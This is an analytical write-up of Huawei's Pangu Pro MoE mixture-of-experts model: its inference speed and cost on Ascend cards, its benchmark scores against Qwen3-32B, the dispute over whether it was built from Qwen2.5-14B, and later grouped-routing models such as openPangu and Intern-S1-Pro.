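SwiftGMM handles the matrix multiplications inside the experts, which took more than half of the total time with many simultaneous requests. The best block size for dividing a matrix depends on how many tokens an expert receives, which changes at every step. SwiftGMM predicts good block sizes from earlier measurements instead of working them out each time. On the 300I Duo, it also loads whole matrices into the chip's fast local memory. The team reported that SwiftGMM kept the data-loading unit busy up to 95 percent of the time, so further tuning of that step would gain little.

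### Results on the 800I A2

The team compared Pangu Pro MoE with two unnamed dense models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with 72 billion, on inputs of 2,048 tokens.

| | Pangu Pro MoE | 32B dense | 72B dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill: time for two prompts (ms) | 424.21 | 604.07 | 1,282.94 |
| Prefill: tokens/s per card | 4,828 | 3,390 | 1,596 |
| Decode, one request: ms per token | 18.44 | 16.26 | 26.88 |
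| Decode, many requests: batch size | 456 | 336 | 228 |
| Decode, many requests: ms per token | 99.31 | 86.34 | 97.74 |
| Decode, many requests: tokens/s per card | 1,148 | 973 | 583 |

The decode figures follow from the batch size, the time per token and the four cards in the test:

$$\frac{456\ \text{requests}}{0.09931\ \text{s}\times 4\ \text{cards}}=1{,}148\ \text{tokens/s per card}$$

The prefill figures work out in the same way with two cards.

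In prefill, Pangu Pro MoE was 42 percent faster than the 32B model and about three times as fast as the 72B model. It uses about half as many parameters per token as the 32B model, so it would be nearly twice as fast if the chips worked equally efficiently on both. But the chips did roughly 30 percent less arithmetic per second on Pangu Pro MoE than on either dense model. Smaller matrices and the extra work of sorting tokens by expert probably explain much of the difference.

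The lead over the 32B model shrank to 18 percent in decode. This fits the memory argument, since with 456 requests Pangu Pro MoE must load more than twice as many weights as the 32B model. The comparison also slightly favours Huawei's model, because the team ran it almost at the 100-millisecond limit but stopped the 32B model at 86. If the 32B model's time per token grows linearly with batch size, it could handle about 400 requests within the limit and produce about 1,000 tokens per second per card, which would cut the lead to about 15 percent.

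For a single request, the 32B model was faster, even though it loads about twice as many weights. The team wrote that Pangu Pro MoE outperforms comparable dense models, without making an exception for this case. At peak bandwidth, loading the weights for one request should take only about 3 of Pangu Pro MoE's 18 milliseconds. Most of the remaining time must go to other work, such as communication and starting each operation, which puts an MoE model at a disadvantage because its layers have more steps.

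Multi-token prediction raised the decode speed to 1,528 tokens per second per card. A small added module drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in one pass, so loading the weights once can yield more than one token. The benefit depends on how many drafted tokens pass the check. The team reported the result "at a high acceptance rate" without giving the rate, and did not test the dense models with the same method. The fair comparison is therefore still between 1,148, the speed without multi-token prediction, and the dense models' 973 and 583.

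The 33 percent gain is not due to multi-token prediction alone, because the higher figure also includes changes that the team called "related optimization". The batch grew from 456 to 584 requests. With a 16-bit cache, 584 requests would need about 77 GB per card, which is more than the chip has, so the team probably also compressed the cache, using a method they describe elsewhere that chooses a precision for each layer.

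All these speed tests used fairly short inputs. In its benchmarks, the team let the model write up to 28,000 tokens, as a reasoning model often needs to. At 32,000 tokens per request, four cards could hold the 16-bit cache for only about 29 requests at a time, so speed per card would be far below 1,148 tokens per second.

### How much of the gain comes from grouping

These comparisons cannot separate the effect of MoGE from the effect of sparsity, since any MoE model with 16 billion active parameters would do less arithmetic than the dense models. Pangu Pro MoE also has fewer layers. The team reports that its cache is 25 percent smaller than the 32B model's and 40 percent smaller than the 72B model's, which is consistent with dense models of 64 and 80 layers, compared with 48 in Pangu Pro MoE. A smaller cache allows larger batches under any routing rule. The team does not say whether the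 dense models ran with 8-bit weights or the MulAttention kernel, which would have helped them too.

The team did not time the same model with Top-K routing, but a rough calculation suggests how much time MoGE might save. If Top-K routing chose experts at random for 456 requests on four devices, the busiest device would handle about 3 percent more computations than an even share. With expert calculations taking about half of the total time, MoGE would save less than 2 percent of that total. With 80 requests, the busiest device would handle about 8 percent more than an even share, and MoGE would save about 4 percent.

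The benefit could be larger for a single request. Under random Top-K routing, the busiest of four devices would load an average of 3.4 routed experts per layer, instead of the two that MoGE guarantees. Real routing would be less even than random routing, so MoGE could also save more time in large batches, but the team did not measure this. On this evidence, most of the measured speed advantage over the dense models probably comes from sparsity, the model's shape and the serving software.

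### Results and costs on the 300I Duo

On two 300I Duo cards, prefill took 1.94 seconds for two prompts, or 1,055 tokens per second per card. On four cards, decode reached 201 tokens per second per card with 80 requests and a latency of 99.5 milliseconds per token. Multi-token prediction raised throughput to 321 tokens per second per card with 128 requests, at a high acceptance rate that the paper again does not specify. A single request took about 50 milliseconds per token.

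The figure of 201 is plausible for this hardware. Each of the eight chips must load about 9 GB of weights and 4 GB of cache per step, which takes about 64 milliseconds at 204 GB per second. That leaves about 35 milliseconds for communication and for calculations that the chips cannot overlap with loading.

The team claimed "an excellent cost-to-performance ratio" for the 300I Duo but gave no prices and tested no other model on it. Hardware Corner's *Huawei’s Atlas 300I Duo offers 96GB VRAM for local LLMs under $1500* (2025) put the price at $1,500 to $2,000 per card before shipping and import fees. At that price, four cards, which together produce 804 tokens per second, cost $6,000 to $8,000. An 800I A2 card produces 5.7 times as many tokens per second as a 300I Duo. Ignoring the rest of the server, the 300I Duo therefore costs less for the same speed only if an 800I A2 card costs more than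 about $8,600 to $11,400.

At maximum power, the 800I A2 produces 2.9 to 3.7 tokens per joule, compared with 1.3 for the 300I Duo. The 800I A2 is more efficient mainly because it shares each loading of the weights among 456 requests, while the 300I Duo reaches the time limit with 80.

### Outside measurements

Outside evidence comes mainly from vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, and its extension for Ascend chips. vLLM's *Multi-NPU (Pangu Pro MoE)* explains how to run the model on four processors and includes sample answers, but gives no speeds. vLLM Ascend's *Release note* (2025) dates experimental support for the 300I series to 22 June 2025 and W8A8 on those cards to 11 July, after Huawei had released the model. vLLM's *Atlas 300I* states that the series supports only eager mode, in which the software starts operations one at a time instead of preparing the whole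 sequence in advance. vLLM users would probably have seen lower speeds than Huawei's team did with its own kernels.

In the forum thread *Npu 310p3 的生成速率* ("Generation speed of the NPU 310P3"), one user reported that eight 310-series chips produced about 6 tokens per second with Qwen2.5-72B, a dense model from Alibaba. The memory bandwidth of the 300I Duo would allow about 11 if the weights were in 16 bits and the user sent one request at a time. Huawei's 50 milliseconds per token for one request corresponds to 20 tokens per second, also on eight chips, but its model has less than a quarter as many active parameters.

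Hardware Corner mentions about 15 tokens per second for the dense model Qwen3-32B, without describing the test. With 8-bit weights and one request, this speed would require 480 GB per second of memory bandwidth, more than the card's 408. The test must have used fewer bits per weight, several requests at once or more than one card, so the figure is of little use for checking Huawei's.

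## Release, benchmark scores, disputed origin and later models, June 2025 to August 2026

Outside developers could run Pangu Pro MoE from 30 June 2025, when Huawei published its weights on GitCode, a Chinese site for sharing code.

### The release and its licence

According to The Decoder's *Huawei is open sourcing AI models from its Pangu series*, Huawei also published basic inference code and tools for large MoE models, and promised to release a dense model with 7 billion parameters soon afterwards. Huawei's model card, *盘古 Pro MoE*, describes the same routing as the May paper. But it lists 15 trillion training tokens, compared with 13 trillion in the paper, and does not explain the difference.

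Huawei released the model under its own Pangu Model License Agreement instead of a standard open-source licence. The model card says the agreement aims to permit use and promote the development of AI. In *Huawei releases an open weight model trained on Huawei Ascend GPUs*, a Hacker News discussion started by the user buyucu, one reader wrote that the licence bans use and installation in the European Union. Another found it strange that Huawei would exclude the EU but not the United States, and pointed to the EU's AI Act. If the readers are right about the ban, "open-weight" describes the model better than "open-source", because standard open-source licences do not exclude whole regions.

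### Scores against Qwen3-32B

*Pangu Pro MoE* reports that Huawei's model outperformed two dense models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Zhipu's GLM-Z1-32B. Huawei's team ran all the tests itself, using the developers' online services where these existed and local copies otherwise.

| Test | Subject | Pangu Pro MoE | Qwen3-32B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 73.7 | 68.2 | +5.5 |
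| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions in many fields | 54.8 | 49.8 | +5.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions in English | 82.6 | 78.6 | +4.0 |
| CMMLU | Exam questions in Chinese | 87.1 | 84.6 | +2.5 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | 91.1 | 89.2 | +1.9 |
| IF-Eval | Following instructions | 85.7 | 84.3 | +1.4 |
| CNMO 2024 | Chinese mathematics olympiad | 70.8 | 70.4 | +0.4 |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 96.8 | 96.6 | +0.2 |
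| MMLU | Exam questions in English | 89.3 | 89.2 | +0.1 |
| CLUEWSC | Pronouns in Chinese | 94.7 | 94.6 | +0.1 |
| DROP | Reading comprehension | 91.2 | 91.3 | −0.1 |
| Arena-Hard | Open-ended requests | 93.6 | 94.7 | −1.1 |
| AIME 2024 | US mathematics competition | 79.2 | 80.4 | −1.2 |
| MMLU-Redux | Corrected MMLU questions | 81.5 | 83.2 | −1.7 |
| MBPP+ | Programming | 80.2 | 82.0 | −1.8 |
| AIME 2025 | US mathematics competition | 68.1 | 70.9 | −2.8 |
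| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 59.6 | 62.6 | −3.0 |

Pangu Pro MoE leads on 10 of the 17 tests, though by less than half a point on four of them. Its average lead across all 17 is about 0.6 points, but without the top three rows, Qwen3-32B would lead by an average of 0.4 points.

Those three tests depend heavily on specialist knowledge. Pangu Pro MoE has more than twice as many total parameters as Qwen3-32B, which probably helps it retain more facts. Qwen3-32B scores higher on both programming tests and both years of the AIME, where long chains of reasoning matter more.

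Some of the gaps are too small to mean much. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so the 1.2-point difference in 2024 is less than half a question. The lead on MATH-500 is one question, and the 5.5-point difference on GPQA-Diamond is only 11 of 198 questions. The leads on SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro are more reliable because those tests have over 26,000 and about 12,000 questions.

The scores look odd on MMLU-Redux, a set of MMLU questions that researchers checked by hand for errors. Gemma3-27B and Llama4-Scout scored about four and five points higher on it than on MMLU, while Pangu Pro MoE scored 7.8 points lower and Qwen3-32B 6.0 points lower. The team does not comment on this. Their software may have misread some models' answers, in which case the true order could be different.

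Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen3-32B are roughly level on these figures, so the claim to outperform Qwen3-32B is too strong. Elsewhere in the paper, the team wrote that Pangu Pro MoE matches the reasoning of the best 32B-class models with only 16 billion active parameters, which fits the scores better. The claim about GLM-Z1-32B is sounder, because Pangu Pro MoE leads on 10 of the 13 tests for which both have scores.

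The team also compared the models before fine-tuning. They name the base version of Qwen3-32B as one of the rivals, but the results table has Qwen2.5-32B, from the previous generation, so the table is no evidence of an advantage over Qwen3. Pangu Pro MoE has the best score on 11 of the 19 tests, including 87.4 on MMLU against 84.2 for Qwen2.5-32B. The team also writes that Pangu Pro MoE dominates C3, a Chinese reading test, although it scored 95.4 there and Qwen2.5-32B scored 96.3.

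### The dispute over the model's origin

Within days of the release, a group called the Honest AGI Community accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) argued that Huawei had used upcycling, which means converting an existing dense model into an MoE model and training it further.

They measured the standard deviation of the entries in each layer's query, key, value and output matrices. This gave every model four curves, which they rescaled and correlated with those of other models. For Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations ran from 0.867 to 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most pairs among the 12 models they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7. As a check, they showed that the curves barely changed in three models fine-tuned from known originals, and stayed similar in one that Alibaba had upcycled.

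These checks show that related models keep similar curves, but they don't rule out similar curves in unrelated models. Twelve models are too few to estimate the test's false-positive rate. Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B also have the same number of layers (48), width (5,120), query heads (40) and key-value heads (8). This would make the attention weights easy to reuse, but it might also make the curves more alike, and Yoon and colleagues did not test separately trained models of identical shape. The group's only explanation for the two models' different tokenizers was a guess that Huawei had replaced part of the vocabulary table. Comparing individual weights would be a stricter test than comparing their spread.

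Huawei denied the accusation on 5 July, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the news site TMTPost. It said it had developed and trained the model on Ascend hardware and had not continued training another company's model. The released code contains a Qwen copyright notice, which is evidence of shared code but not of shared weights. Liang and Li, in *Whistleblower exposes Huawei's PanGu AI model copycat scandal*, then covered an anonymous letter whose writer claimed inside knowledge of copying at Huawei. Its claims remain unverified.

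If the accusation is true, Huawei misreported how it trained the model, and Alibaba deserves part of the credit for the scores. The model would also be much weaker evidence that Ascend processors can train a competitive model from scratch. The routing rule and the speed measurements do not depend on where the weights came from.

### Huawei's next model of similar size

Huawei's *openPangu-R-72B-2512* describes a successor to Pangu Pro MoE at a similar scale, with 74 billion total parameters and 15 billion active. The "2512" in its name suggests that it dates from December 2025. The model uses eight of 80 routed experts per token, plus two shared experts. Four of its 50 layers are dense.

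Huawei says it balances load with an "adaptive" form of the bias-based method that DeepSeek had introduced. The original method's fixed step can make the load swing back and forth. If two experts have nearly equal scores for many tokens, one step may move all those tokens from the first expert to the second, and the next step may move them back. A smaller step prevents this but takes longer to correct a large imbalance. Huawei's version changes the step size during training to reduce these swings, though the model card gives no formula.

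The card does not mention groups, which Huawei had presented seven months earlier as the solution to uneven load. The model may still use MoGE. Its 80 experts divide evenly into eight groups of ten, and the bias could have replaced the auxiliary loss that Pangu Pro MoE used to balance experts within each group. The router's code would show whether the groups remain. If the router chooses freely among all 80 experts, then Huawei accepted some waiting between devices in exchange for a wider choice of experts.

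The new model can either answer quickly or reason at length before answering. It scores much higher than Pangu Pro MoE on most of the tests they share.

| Test | Pangu Pro MoE | openPangu-R-72B-2512, fast | openPangu-R-72B-2512, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 82.6 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 73.7 | 76.8 | 83.2 |
| SuperGPQA | 54.8 | 58.9 | 64.2 |
| IF-Eval | 85.7 | 86.3 | 79.1 |
| AIME 2024 | 79.2 | 75.6 | 89.0 |
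| AIME 2025 | 68.1 | 60.6 | 81.3 |
| CNMO 2024 | 70.8 | 77.8 | 82.8 |

In slow mode, it gained about 10 points on both AIME 2024 and GPQA-Diamond and 13 on AIME 2025, but lost almost 7 on instruction following. LiveCodeBench is missing from the table because Huawei used problems from different periods for the two models.

The scores are weak evidence about the effect of the change in balancing, because Huawei changed much else. It trained the new model on 24 trillion tokens, up from 13 trillion for Pangu Pro MoE, which took roughly 1.7 times as much computation. It also redesigned the attention layers, reducing the key-value heads from eight to four. Each key is longer, but the key-value cache is still 37.5 percent smaller. Another change cut the largest activations during training from the order of 1,000 to the order of 100, which makes the model easier to convert to 8-bit numbers.

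### Grouped routing in Intern-S1-Pro

A team at Shanghai AI Laboratory used the same selection pattern in a much larger model. *Intern-S1-Pro* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which has one trillion parameters and works with scientific text, images and measurements. The experts in each layer are grouped by the device that stores them. For each token, the router picks the best expert from each of eight groups, exactly as in Pangu Pro MoE. The team presents this "Grouped Router" as its own proposal, and the paper's 53 references include neither Huawei's paper nor Alibaba's earlier work on expert prototypes.

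Huawei had argued for grouping mainly because it shortens waiting times. Zou and colleagues add that it also helps manage memory. During training, a device has to keep intermediate results for every token it receives, so a surge in tokens can exhaust its memory and stop the run. If each token uses eight experts and the router chooses freely among eight devices, one device could receive up to eight times its even share. Grouping fixes each device's share in advance, so engineers know how much memory to reserve.

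The team found that uneven load was particularly severe in post-training (fine-tuning and reinforcement learning), and that a balancing loss reduced it but did not eliminate it. Grouping may therefore be more useful in training than Huawei's evidence suggests, since that evidence came from large batches and only two devices per set of experts. Zou and colleagues report that Intern-S1-Pro is four times the size of its predecessor, Intern-S1, but that training efficiency fell by only about 20 percent. Many changes to the training software, as well as the router, contributed to that figure.

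The two routers differ in how they learn. Intern-S1-Pro rescales the weights of the selected experts so they sum to one. With ordinary gradients, the main training objective would then not adjust the router's scores for the unselected experts. The team therefore computes the gradient as if the weights came from a softmax over all the experts, so every token adjusts every score. MoGE's published formula has a similar effect without this step, because it applies the softmax to all 64 experts and does not rescale the result.

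One of the team's experiments relates to the main objection to grouping, that it can force a token to use a poor expert. The team created Intern-S1-Pro by adding experts to Intern-S1, whose router had chosen freely among experts. For each token, the old router ranked the eight experts it selected. The team compared two ways of forming the new groups. The first put a different one of these eight experts in each group. The second gave every group experts that had often ranked first or second, although several groups then started with similar experts.

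The team tried both on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model for 2,000 training steps. With strong experts in every group, the model slightly outperformed the original. With the eight different experts spread across the groups, its score fell by more than 20 points. Zou and colleagues suspect that experts that often rank first are better trained, and that every group needs some of them. This makes sense, because a grouped router must take an expert from each group even when no expert in that group suits the token.

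The experiment concerns the starting point of training, so it does not show whether grouping or free choice gives the better final model. It does suggest that developers cannot safely impose groups on an existing Top-K model without planning which experts go where. If Huawei trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch, this problem would not have arisen, because the experts would have developed within their groups.

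### openPangu 2.0 and the limit of eight groups

Huawei announced openPangu 2.0 on 12 June 2026 and planned to release its components from 30 June, according to AI-Radar's *Huawei Launches openPangu 2.0*. For the smaller model, openPangu-2.0-Flash, mrexodia's *openPangu-2.0-Flash GGUF*, a version converted for other software, lists 92 billion parameters, of which about 6 billion are active. The larger model, openPangu-2.0-Pro, has 505 billion parameters, of which 18 billion are active, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI Drops Weights and Code* (2026). Huawei says it did all the pre-training on Ascend 910B processors.

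| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active parameters (billions) | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Pro MoE | 72 | 16.5 | 23% |
| openPangu-R-72B-2512 | 74 | 15 | 20% |
| openPangu-2.0-Flash | 92 | 6 | 7% |
| openPangu-2.0-Pro | 505 | 18 | 4% |

The active share has fallen sharply since Pangu Pro MoE, though these numbers do not show how the newer routers balance load. Grouping becomes harder as models grow, because a token that uses eight experts can draw on at most eight groups, while a larger model may need more than eight cards. At one byte per parameter, the weights of openPangu-2.0-Pro take up 505 GB. Eight 64 GB cards hold 512 GB, which leaves almost no room for the key-value cache, so the model needs more than eight.

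If it ran on 16 cards and used eight experts per token, the router could not select one expert on every card. Engineers could assign two cards to each group and split every expert between them, much as Huawei did with pairs of chips on the 300I Duo. All the cards would still do equal work, but they would process smaller matrices, which is less efficient, and exchange more data. Engineers could instead store whole experts on each card and use a bias or a penalty to even out the load within each pair, but this would bring back some of the waiting that MoGE was meant to remove.
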